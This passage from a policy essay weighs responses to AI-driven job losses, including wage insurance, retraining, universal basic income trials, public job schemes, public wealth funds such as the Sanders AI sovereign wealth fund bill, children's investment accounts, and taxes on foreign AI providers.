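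Some American evidence supports the idea. Budd and McCall found in 1997 that unionised blue-collar workers who lost their jobs were about 23% more likely to receive unemployment benefits than similar workers without a union, though differences between unionised and other firms may explain some of that gap. Hertel-Fernandez reports a poll in which at least half of voters supported the scheme after hearing arguments for and against. The proposal is also meant to strengthen unions, and legislators who dislike unions would probably oppose it for that reason, even if it got more people their benefits.

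### Wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over to help offset the lower pay that often follows a layoff. It paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, and so could get wage insurance, with similar people who lost theirs just before and could not. The eligible workers were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. They also earned about $18,000 more over four years, mainly because they spent less time out of work.

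Economists had worried that a wage subsidy would lead people to take the first poor job they found and get stuck in it, as the NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* explains. Given the earnings results, this is unlikely to be a large problem. Hyman and colleagues also calculate that the programme paid for itself, because recipients drew fewer benefits and paid more tax.

Studies of Canadian and German schemes were less encouraging, finding no big effect on how quickly people returned to work, according to *What if the government insured you against a pay cut?*, a *Financial Times* column. The American estimate is good evidence, but it comes from one programme and applies only to people close to 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

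The old rules would also help few people displaced by AI. A clerk whose pay fell from $47,000 to $35,250 would receive $5,875 a year until the benefit ran out. A programmer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $90,000 would get nothing, because the new wage is above the limit, and a 30-year-old would be too young to qualify. Raising both limits would cost more, though probably still far less than year-long unemployment benefits. *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) called the idea potentially bipartisan, and *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) estimates the cost of a plan for workers displaced by AI.

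Wage insurance may change who gets jobs without creating more of them. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French scheme that gave young unemployed graduates intensive help with their job search, and varied the share of job seekers who received it across 235 local areas. Those who got help found work faster, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. Wage insurance could have the same effect. It would help bookkeepers in a city with plenty of vacancies, but where vacancies were scarce, it would mostly help subsidised workers get jobs that others would have taken, and the programme would no longer pay for itself.

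### Retraining

Retraining has a mixed record, and two major studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance reached opposite conclusions. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* nevertheless calls skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption".

In an official 2012 evaluation, Schochet and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers who had not taken part. Participants earned less in the first two years, while many were in class, and were still no better off after four. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found that workers whose petitions the government approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years than workers whose petitions it rejected.

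The studies probably disagree because they chose their comparison groups differently. People who sign up for retraining may already expect trouble finding work, and Mathematica could match them with others only on characteristics that appear in the records. Hyman relied on some government investigators approving more petitions than others, so luck partly decided which workers got help. His method is stronger, and ten years is long enough for the benefits of training to appear. But the yearly gain he found had disappeared by the end of the decade, and it comes from the whole package of aid rather than from training alone.

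Only 37% of those who trained under the programme found work in the occupation they had trained for, according to Meyers and Besanko in *Adjusting to Automation*. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that wage insurance and training in Virginia may have had similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. If so, wage insurance is the better choice for older workers, because nobody has to guess which occupation will be hiring in two years. AI makes that guess harder. For example, someone who left bookkeeping in 2023 to learn web design would have trained for another occupation exposed to AI.

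### Cash for everyone

The United States has about 270 million adults, so a UBI of $1,000 a month would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. That is 69% of the $4.7 trillion in federal revenue that ITIF used in its estimates, and 62% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the government collected in fiscal year 2025. If eight million people had been displaced, 97% of the money would go to people who had not been. The payment would replace about a quarter of the clerk's old pay and 9% of the programmer's.

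The gross cost overstates the burden because most people would also pay more tax. A flat tax of about 12.5% on all personal income, roughly $26 trillion a year, would cover the cost. Someone with a $40,000 income would pay $5,000 in tax and gain $7,000 overall, while someone with $96,000 would break even. But everyone would keep 12.5 cents less of each extra dollar they earned.

OpenResearch's trial, the largest American trial of a guaranteed income, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year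 lower than the comparison group's, so the $12,000 a year they received left them about $10,500 better off.

Recipients did not find better jobs, and most did not study more. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. In the first year, stress fell and people had enough to eat more often, but these improvements faded. The trial weakens the hope that cash lets people hold out for a much better career, but it also somewhat eases the fear that they would stop working.

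In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no duty to look for work, and let them keep it if they found a job. The payment matched the basic unemployment benefit, so the trial tested the effect of removing the conditions. Recipients had a much stronger reason to take a job, but in the first year they worked no more days than other unemployed people. In the second year they worked about six days more, but the government tightened the benefit rules for other unemployed people that year, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the trial. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives, though under a third of them answered the survey.

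**Alaska.** Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states whose employment had followed the same path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people in work and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023) looked at the months around each payment and found that employers wanted more workers while some people wanted to work less, with a small net fall in work over the year. Of the three cases, only Alaska paid nearly everyone, but its dividend is about a tenth of the UBI in the table.

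These studies show that most people go on working when they receive a modest amount of cash. They can't show what a national payment would do, for reasons that a bigger sample of the same kind would not fix:

- **Prices.** A thousand people spread over Chicago and Dallas do not affect rents. If every tenant in a city had another $1,000 a month and builders could not add homes quickly, landlords would take part of the money.
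- **Wages.** When one recipient works less, an employer can hire someone else at the same wage. If millions did, employers might raise pay to attract staff, or buy more AI.
- **Taxes.** Nobody in the trials paid the extra tax that would fund the scheme. The trials measure how people respond to having more money, but not how they respond to keeping less of what they earn.

Some larger experiments do measure effects on prices. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya, equal to roughly 15% of local output in the villages that received most. Prices rose by only about 0.1%, and local output rose by around $2.50 for each dollar given. This suggests that large payments need not cause inflation where shops and workers have spare capacity. But foreign donors funded the Kenyan payments, and similar payments could raise rents in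 American cities with a housing shortage.

A UBI's effect on how much people work would also matter less if AI made jobs scarce throughout the economy, which is the situation people propose it for. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu considers disincentives to work generally limited, and less relevant in that situation. If there are more people than jobs, someone who decides to work less leaves an opening for someone else.

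### Jobs

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the goal to be full employment rather than a dividend if AI destroys many jobs. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects that UBI and similar plans undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work, and ignore how much workers' bargaining power depends on jobs being plentiful. He also argues that paying everyone would leave little money for creating jobs, and that the country would miss a chance to employ people in work that needs doing, such as care.

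The table supports the complaint about money, since a UBI would cost eight times as much as public jobs for all eight million people. The best recent evidence on the value of work itself comes from Marienthal, a small town south of Vienna that is now part of Gramatneusiedl. It became famous in the 1930s when sociologists studied the effects of its textile mill closing. The unemployed had more free time but did less with it, and many lost track of the day.

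In October 2020 Austria's public employment service offered a job to every resident of the town of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least a year. People took a course of about two months, then moved to a subsidised job with a private employer or one created for them, such as gardening or carpentry, at normal union rates. Nobody lost benefits for refusing, and nearly everyone accepted.

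Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted 62 people into similar pairs and drew lots to decide who in each pair would be given a job first. Four months later, they compared those who had started with those still waiting. They also compared the town with a mix of similar towns. Participants had higher incomes, felt more secure, and reported more structure to their day, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them. Their physical health did not change. In the town as a whole, long-term unemployment almost disappeared. The employment service put the cost at about €30,000 a year per person, close to its estimate of what a long-term unemployed person costs the state.

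The Marienthal trial had only a few dozen participants, and the service could place some of them with private firms because Vienna was nearby. The trial compared a job with unemployment benefits rather than an equal sum of unconditional cash, so it cannot settle Sperling's dispute with supporters of UBI. It shows that most long-term unemployed people want to work when offered a decent job, and that participants gained more than money.

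Sperling also points to the 1930s, when advisers told President Franklin Roosevelt that sending cheques to the unemployed would be cheaper than employing them, and he chose jobs. According to research Sperling cites, people who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men on public land, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. Aizer, Eli and colleagues compared men who stayed in the corps for longer and shorter periods. They also found gains in longevity and lifetime earnings, but no improvement in employment or wages soon after the men left.

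Public jobs can raise pay outside the programme too, because private employers have to compete with them. In a study by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, an Indian state improved its rural job scheme in randomly chosen sub-districts of about 60,000 people each. Poor households there earned substantially more, and nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from private work. If AI had lowered wages, higher private pay would help people who never took a public job, but it would also make them more expensive to employ compared with using AI.

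Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act, a bill before Congress, would create paid jobs for the two million long-term unemployed, according to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026). Employing all of them at $50,000 each would cost about $100 billion a year. Edwards (2026), a labour economist, would let people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. She considers the loss of employer health insurance a bigger obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed than the government's ability to run such a scheme. Public jobs with health cover would remove that obstacle for those who took them.

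### Do such programmes idle workers?

Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, reject all three kinds of help in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026). They argue that past efforts did little for workers in transition and raised costs for everyone else, and that such efforts could idle millions. In their view, new technology makes a country richer by freeing people to do more valuable work, and aid slows their move to it.

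There is some reason to doubt that training and public jobs help displaced people back into ordinary work. The Mathematica evaluation found no gain from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of job programmes from around the world and found that public-sector jobs had little or no effect on whether people later found ordinary work. Training did better, but usually only after two or three years.

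The objection that support discourages work doesn't apply to wage insurance, which pays only people who have gone back to work. Unemployment benefits do delay some returns, but claimants whose states ended their benefits early, in 2021, made up only about a twentieth of the lost benefits through earnings. The OpenResearch cash trial found a modest reduction in work, and Finland's found none. The evidence therefore suggests that support reduces work, but that the loss is small compared with the income people receive.

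Solon and Gramm also assume that displaced workers have better work to move to. In the past they usually did, but even then the long-serving Pennsylvania workers did not regain their old pay, although they received little government help that might have discouraged them from seeking work. If AI left fewer jobs than workers, withdrawing aid would make people search harder, but there would still be too few jobs.

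### Temporary, long or permanent

For a temporary fall in labour demand, insurance is the best of the three. It is the cheapest way to support people until hiring recovers, and the payments end as they return to work. Short-time work, which Germany used in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, does the same. But up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. An AI shock could therefore look like an ordinary downturn at first, and a government might spend a year supporting jobs that would not return.

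If the fall in labour demand is long but other work still exists, displaced people need more than short-term support. Benefits that last a year or more give them time to search, wage insurance makes a lower-paid job easier to accept, and retraining may suit younger workers, who have decades left to use it. Public jobs would help people who are still out of work after a year, as in Marienthal, and would be worth most in towns where one employer or occupation had dominated. A UBI would be a poor fit because most of the money would go to people who had kept their jobs.

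Insurance can't handle a permanent fall in labour demand, because it relies on most people keeping their jobs in any one year and on claimants going back to work. That leaves jobs and cash, and the choice between them depends heavily on how many people need support. At $50,000 a job, a job guarantee would cost less than a $1,000-a-month UBI until about 65 million people were using it. Well before that, however, a government would struggle to find enough useful work that people did better than machines. Care for children and old people is the best candidate, since many families would prefer a person even if AI could do the job. An income guarantee that shrank as other income rose would be far cheaper than a UBI, but it would reduce the reward for taking a part-time job.

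Nobody will know at the start which kind of fall it is, so Marinescu would set up two tiers in advance. The first would extend benefits and add retraining and wage insurance for people displaced by AI. The second would provide an income guarantee if joblessness became widespread and lasting. Anthropic also wants help to grow with the size of the disruption. Unlike Marinescu's insurance, its plan includes support for rules that slow layoffs at every firm if displacement outran the economy's ability to adapt. It argues that a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Such rules would allow time for training and new hiring, but they would also hold back the extra output that a government would need to fund everything else.

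## Should the public own a share of the AI economy?

Taxes, benefits and public jobs redistribute the gains from automation after others have received them. A government could instead spread the ownership of capital so that more people receive the gains directly, which economists call predistribution. If AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, people who own some capital would benefit from the same shift that lowers their wages.

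In the earlier example where wages did not grow, output rose from 100 to 150 and the richest tenth took 45 of the extra 50. If a public fund had owned a fifth of all capital from the start and paid its income equally to everyone, the other nine-tenths would have gained 13 instead of 5, with no change in any tax rate. Korinek and Lockwood add that public ownership works as insurance. The fund's returns would stay modest if AI stalled and would probably rise if AI transformed the economy, which is when wage taxes would bring in less.

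The hard part is acquiring the capital, since a fifth of American household wealth is about $37 trillion.

### How Alaska and Norway do it

Alaska and Norway used oil money to build public wealth funds, which are state-owned pools of assets whose returns serve the public. Alaskan voters amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. Six trustees appointed by the governor oversee the investments. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, and by law they take about 5% of its average value each year.

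The Alaska Permanent Fund held over $89 billion in mid-2026, according to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 per resident, but the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists a dividend of $1,200, including a $200 energy payment. Most of the money goes to public services in a state with no income tax. The fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

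Alaskans can count on getting a dividend, but not on its size. Legislators have set it in budget negotiations since 2017, and it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. For 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and legislators approved $1,000, the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, as KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports. The Juneau Empire notes that dividends since 2020 have been larger in election years.

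Norway's fund is far larger, passing 20 trillion kroner, about $2 trillion, in 2025, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. The money comes from state holdings in oil and gas fields and from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits. Parliament approves the investment rules, and a unit of the central bank invests the money only abroad, normally holding no more than 10% of any one company. The government may spend about 3% of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation, through the ordinary budget, and individuals receive no dividend.

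Both funds started with oil in the ground that the state already owned. The United States has no such claim on AI companies, so it would have to buy a stake, take one or persuade the companies to give it one.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would take a public stake in AI companies through a 50% tax paid in newly issued shares. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, the chips that go into them, or advanced robotics. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, so existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from the AI part, which would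 be very hard for a firm like Google that uses AI in most of its products.

A new seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors for each company's board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this hurt other shareholders. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker draw up. No more than four could belong to one party, but the minority party would have only a consulting role in filling five of the seven seats and no role in filling the other two.

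Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing.

### Would it pay $1,000 a person?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates a first payment of more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for 342 million people.

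The $7 trillion figure is harder to check. It implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion, but OpenAI and Anthropic account for only $1.8 trillion of that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts OpenAI at $852 billion, and Newsday (2026) puts Anthropic at $965 billion. Almost nine-tenths of the fund would have to come from chip makers, cloud companies and others, many of whose AI businesses have no separate market price.

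| Case | Size of fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate, 5% payout | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Same, after share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| Sanders's fund, paying out only company dividends of about 1.15% | $7 trillion | $80 billion | $235 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic only, 5% payout | $0.9 trillion | $45 billion | $130 |
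| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic only, 5% payout | $0.09 trillion | $4.5 billion | $13 |

If share prices halved, the payment would soon halve too, because the bill averages the fund's value over only one year, while Alaska averages over five. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public is "not going to lose any money" in a crash. That is true in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for the shares, but a family of four that had come to rely on $4,100 a year would get about $2,050.

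The third row shows a bigger problem, because this one could arise without a crash. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Large American companies pay dividends of a little over 1% of their market value a year. To send the fund 5%, the AI companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, since private shareholders would receive the same per share. That is roughly what all the large companies in the S&P 500 index paid in 2025. As half-owner, the commission could push for such dividends, but companies would then have less to spend on research and data centres.

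Even the full $1,020 is only about 2% of a clerk's $47,000 pay. A fund paying out 5% would need $65 trillion to give every adult $1,000 a month, more than the richest 1% of households own. The $1,020 looks small because the bill's supporters would divide $350 billion among everyone. Divided among eight million displaced workers, the same money would come to almost $44,000 each, well above a year of average unemployment benefits.

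An AI-only fund is also imperfect insurance against job losses. If AI disappoints, the fund loses value, but this does little harm because few people lose their jobs. But if competition kept AI companies' profits low, as in Price and Suresh's scenario, the fund could lose value while AI displaced many workers. A fund that owned shares across the whole stock market would be better protected, because it would also own companies that use AI.

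### Taking shares or buying them

A government could build the same fund by buying $7 trillion of shares at market price, but it would gain much less. If it borrowed the money at 4.5% and the shares returned 7.5%, it would keep the difference, $210 billion a year, or about $610 a person. Share prices already include the AI profits investors expect, so the public would do better than this only if AI turned out more profitable than investors expect. If prices halved, the government would still owe $7 trillion but hold shares worth only $3.5 trillion, a loss of about $10,000 per American.

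If the government acquired the shares through a tax, current owners would bear the cost. Based on who owns publicly traded stock, households outside the richest tenth would bear only about 7% of it, mainly through their retirement savings.

A stronger objection is that public stakes would discourage future investment. In the earlier example, where only one of ten AI companies succeeded, a state that took half of the winner and shared none of the losses would leave investors with $6 billion for the $10 billion they put in. Norway takes a larger share of oil profits than Sanders would take of AI companies, but it also covers most of the cost of dry wells through deductions and refunds.

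A surprise levy avoids this problem because it falls on investments people have already made, which in theory also makes it better than a continuing tax on ordinary returns. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical, since investors who have seen the state take shares once will expect it to do so again. The Sanders bill would confirm that expectation, because any company that later passed $200 million in AI sales would also lose half its shares.

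The tax would also apply each time a company issued more shares. If a company worth $10 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raised $1 billion by selling new shares, it would have to give the fund one new share for each one it sold. If the company were then worth $11 billion, the fund would hold $5.5 billion, the new investors $1 billion, and the earlier private owners $4.5 billion, down from $5 billion. Those owners would agree to the sale only if they expected the money to add at least $2 billion to the company's value. Borrowing would not trigger the tax, so AI companies would probably borrow more, which would make a crash more dangerous.

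Nobody knows whether the courts would allow the bill's levy. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, but companies can normally pay a tax in money and keep control of their boards. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than one on income, among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, presumably to avoid that rule. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open how far Congress can tax gains that owners have not yet turned into income.

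A slower method avoids most of these difficulties. The government could tax profits or large capital gains in the ordinary way and invest the money in a broad fund. If it saved $200 billion a year and earned 5% after inflation, the fund would hold $6.6 trillion after twenty years. But the fund would not help people displaced in the next few years, and saving for it would compete with their benefits for money.

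### A smaller stake by agreement

President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. In June 2026 he told reporters that he would soon discuss with AI companies an arrangement where "the American public essentially becomes a partner". His administration has already taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, by the American Action Forum's count. The best known is 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, for which the government paid about $8.9 billion. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400% in the eleven months to July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Even after that rise, the stake was worth only about $130 per American.

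In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. In July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its stock. All the leading American AI developers would do the same through a shared fund modelled on Alaska's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*). Based on the figures in the table, a 5% stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each American about $13 a year.

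Given that price, critics suspect that the companies have other motives. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

When the reports appeared, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If the government owned shares in OpenAI, it would profit from an early release. It already has some conflict of interest, because the 21% corporate tax gives it a claim on every company's profits. But the tax applies to all companies equally, and a stake in a few could tempt officials to protect those few from new rivals.

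Sanders wants influence over the companies at least as much as the money, and these two aims conflict. He says board members could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, but some of those decisions would also produce the profits that pay the dividend. The American Action Forum adds that one commission with directors at every major AI company would give competitors a common owner. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but the ban would be hard to enforce when all the commission's directors have the same goals.

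Supporters reply that these complaints overlook what people would gain as citizens as well as investors. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) call this a civic dividend in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. The point is fair if the main worry is that a handful of executives will decide how fast to automate, but a government can also restrain companies by regulating them, without owning their shares. For sharing income, the better design is closer to Norway's, with small stakes in many companies and managers who have no political goals.

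### Accounts for children

Giving people individual accounts, rather than keeping the assets in a state fund, makes it harder for a legislature to cut the payment. The United States has begun to set up such accounts for children under a 2025 law. "Trump Accounts" opened on 4 July 2026, and on 1 October the Treasury enrolled every remaining child under 18 with a Social Security number, bringing the total to about 70 million, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). By December the accounts held over $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026), which works out to about $130 per child.

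The Treasury pays $1,000 into the Trump Accounts of citizens born from 2025 to 2028 (McDermott, *Trump Accounts*, Congressional Research Service, 2026). Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money must go into funds that track the overall US stock market (White House, *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids*, 2025).

If the shares return 5% a year after inflation, a child who receives only the $1,000 will have about $2,400 at 18. A child whose family adds the full $5,000 every year will have about $143,000. The accounts therefore give everyone a little capital but let richer families build up much more.

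Some children will not get even the $1,000. In June only about 39% of those entitled to it had signed up (InvestmentNews, *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups*, 2026). Automatic enrolment has not fully solved this, because a parent must still claim the account through an app before the Treasury pays (Newsroom America, *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026).

Anthropic wants the government to make these accounts permanent and extend them to adults, starting with young people entering work and employees in the occupations most exposed to AI. Holders could spend the money on retraining or moving house, and AI companies could contribute some of their own shares. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for job losses that come soon. Giving $5,000 to each of about 210 million working-age adults would cost the government just over $1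 trillion. After ten years of growth at 5% a year, each account would hold about $8,100, or nine weeks of the clerk's pay.

The Sanders bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of an AI wealth fund. In its June framework, though, Anthropic mentions such funds and shares for workers only as possible responses to the most severe disruption, and says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

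### Employee ownership

Some people would rather give workers shares in the company that employs them. About 15 million Americans are in employee stock ownership plans, in which a trust holds company shares for the staff. Workers who own shares might also vote to automate more slowly, or to retrain people instead of dismissing them.

But a stake in one's employer replaces little of a lost wage. Suppose a firm's 100 employees earn $50,000 each and together own 30% of it. The firm replaces 40 of them with AI that costs 30% of their wages. It saves $1.4 million a year, and the employees' share is $420,000, or $4,200 for each of the original 100. The 40 who were replaced each lose $50,000 a year in wages. Even if the staff had owned the whole firm, they would have lost $2 million in wages and gained $1.4 million in profit, with the other $600,000 going to the AI supplier. They would come out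 ahead only if the firm grew or the 40 found other work.

Employee ownership also exposes a worker's savings and job to the same risk. Many employees of the energy company Enron lost both when it collapsed in 2001. The danger would be greatest at firms that AI drives out of business, such as a call centre whose customers switch to a chatbot. Their staff would own shares in the failing firm, while the gains went to the owners of other companies. AI companies could share their own gains more widely with staff, but the Sanders bill would discourage this because each share given to an employee would mean another for the Treasury.

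### A pledge to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies bind themselves now to give away part of any extremely large future profits. It defines "extremely large" relative to world output, which is now about $120 trillion a year. In one illustration, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of any profits above 10%.

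At those rates, a company earning $200 billion a year would give away only about $0.8 billion, while one earning $2 trillion would give about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign the pledge in return for goodwill from governments and staff, because it costs almost nothing today. It would also discourage investment less than the Sanders tax, since it applies only to profits that few investors count on.

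The pledge becomes expensive just when it starts to matter, so a company approaching the threshold would have good reason to renegotiate or to move profits into an affiliate that never signed. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and left everything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it. It removed the caps in a restructuring in October 2025, while it was still losing money, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company instead.

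## What of countries that lose the jobs but do not host the AI firms?

The American proposals for public funds and children's accounts would pay Americans. But AI can displace people wherever firms use it, and in any country that sells work to those firms. The leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and they will probably book most of their profits at home or in countries with low taxes. Every other government has to support its own displaced workers with the taxes it can collect.

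Suppose a British insurer employs a clerk at a total cost of £40,000 a year. About a third of that goes to the state in taxes, which is typical of rich countries. The insurer replaces the clerk with an American company's AI service for £12,000 a year. If it keeps the £28,000 saving as profit, it pays £7,000 in corporation tax, so the state is about £6,000 a year worse off before it pays any benefits. The insurer deducts the £12,000 as a business expense, and the AI company pays tax on its profit wherever it books it. According to Wossnig, OpenAI's British and European customers sign contracts with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent.

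### A simulated Britain

The earlier figures on AI owners' rent come from a simulation that Wossnig designed partly to study a country in this position. It has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and a foreign owner of the AI. Every payment by one is a receipt for another, so money cannot appear from nowhere. Half the workers do routine work alongside robots, and the other half do office work alongside AI, which takes over nearly all office tasks on a preset schedule. The foreign owner charges a fee equal to a quarter of what the office half produces, or about 13% of national output.

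British corporation tax does not tax the fee, because firms deduct it as a business expense. The tax also raises almost nothing from the machines, because competition eventually removes the ordinary profit on them. The table shows the long-run effect of other taxes.

| Policy | Revenue from taxes on companies, robots and AI (share of output) | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
|---|---|---|
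| No new tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The levy is based on sales to British customers, so it raises the same amount wherever the AI company puts its servers. The company can still reduce its bill by booking those sales through a subsidiary elsewhere. With both the levy and the tax on the fee in force, this avoidance cuts revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

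The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the owner spends its British income on shares in British firms. If it took all the money home instead, it would end up owning no British shares, but output would be about a quarter lower because less would be invested in Britain. Wossnig thinks the actual outcome would fall between these two cases.

In a further version, some displaced workers become unemployed and draw benefits. Unemployment settles at 10% to 20% if new tasks replace many of the old ones, and heads towards half the workforce if none do. Wossnig concludes that the safety net is affordable only if the government taxes the AI owner's profits to fund it, but the reported results are a little weaker than that. With income tax alone, the government's net worth settles at a low level. With both taxes on AI, it recovers to more than twice annual output. The government runs out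 of money only in a more extreme case, where the AI owner's fee grows to nearly half of output.

Wossnig took the model's settings from general research and did not fit them to British data, so the ranking of the taxes is more useful than the percentages. The size of the fee is an assumption about a mature market, since leading AI companies still spend more than they earn. In the model, output also never falls below what the economy can produce, which rules out a recession caused by the layoffs.

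### What a country could tax

**Digital services taxes** charge large technology companies a percentage of their revenue from a country's users, because companies can move their profits abroad more easily than they can move their customers. Britain's 2% tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so it misses most sales of AI to businesses. It raises about £800 million a year, whereas the simulated levy, at 3.7% of output, would raise about £110 billion.

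The levy also works in the simulation because the AI owner pays it out of its profits. In practice, Amazon and Google responded to the British tax by raising their fees for British sellers and advertisers by about 2%. A dominant AI company might do the same, leaving British customers to bear much of the tax. A tax on revenue also falls on companies that are losing money.

Under a **withholding tax**, the customer holds back part of a payment to a foreign company and sends it to the tax office. The simulated rate of 30% is well above what tax treaties usually allow, and the treaty between Britain and the United States sets the rate on royalties at zero. Britain would have to renegotiate or break that treaty to tax royalties paid to US companies this way.

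Under the global minimum tax agreed in 2021, large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a company books $100 million of profit in a tax haven that charges nothing, the haven can collect the missing $15 million itself. If it does not, the company's home country can, and if neither does, the other countries where the company operates can collect the money and share it.

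In January 2026 more than 145 countries agreed to change the global minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*. American multinationals are now exempt from its second and third steps for financial years starting in 2026 or later, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). They still have to pay top-up taxes on profits booked in countries that charge such taxes, as the law firm Fenwick explains. At that stage only the United States qualified for the exemption, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, so Chinese companies did not benefit.

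The exemption followed a deal in June 2025 between the United States and the rest of the G7 group of rich countries. In return, American lawmakers dropped a proposed tax from their spending bill, according to the accounting firm RSM. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges prefer the result to abandoning the minimum tax.

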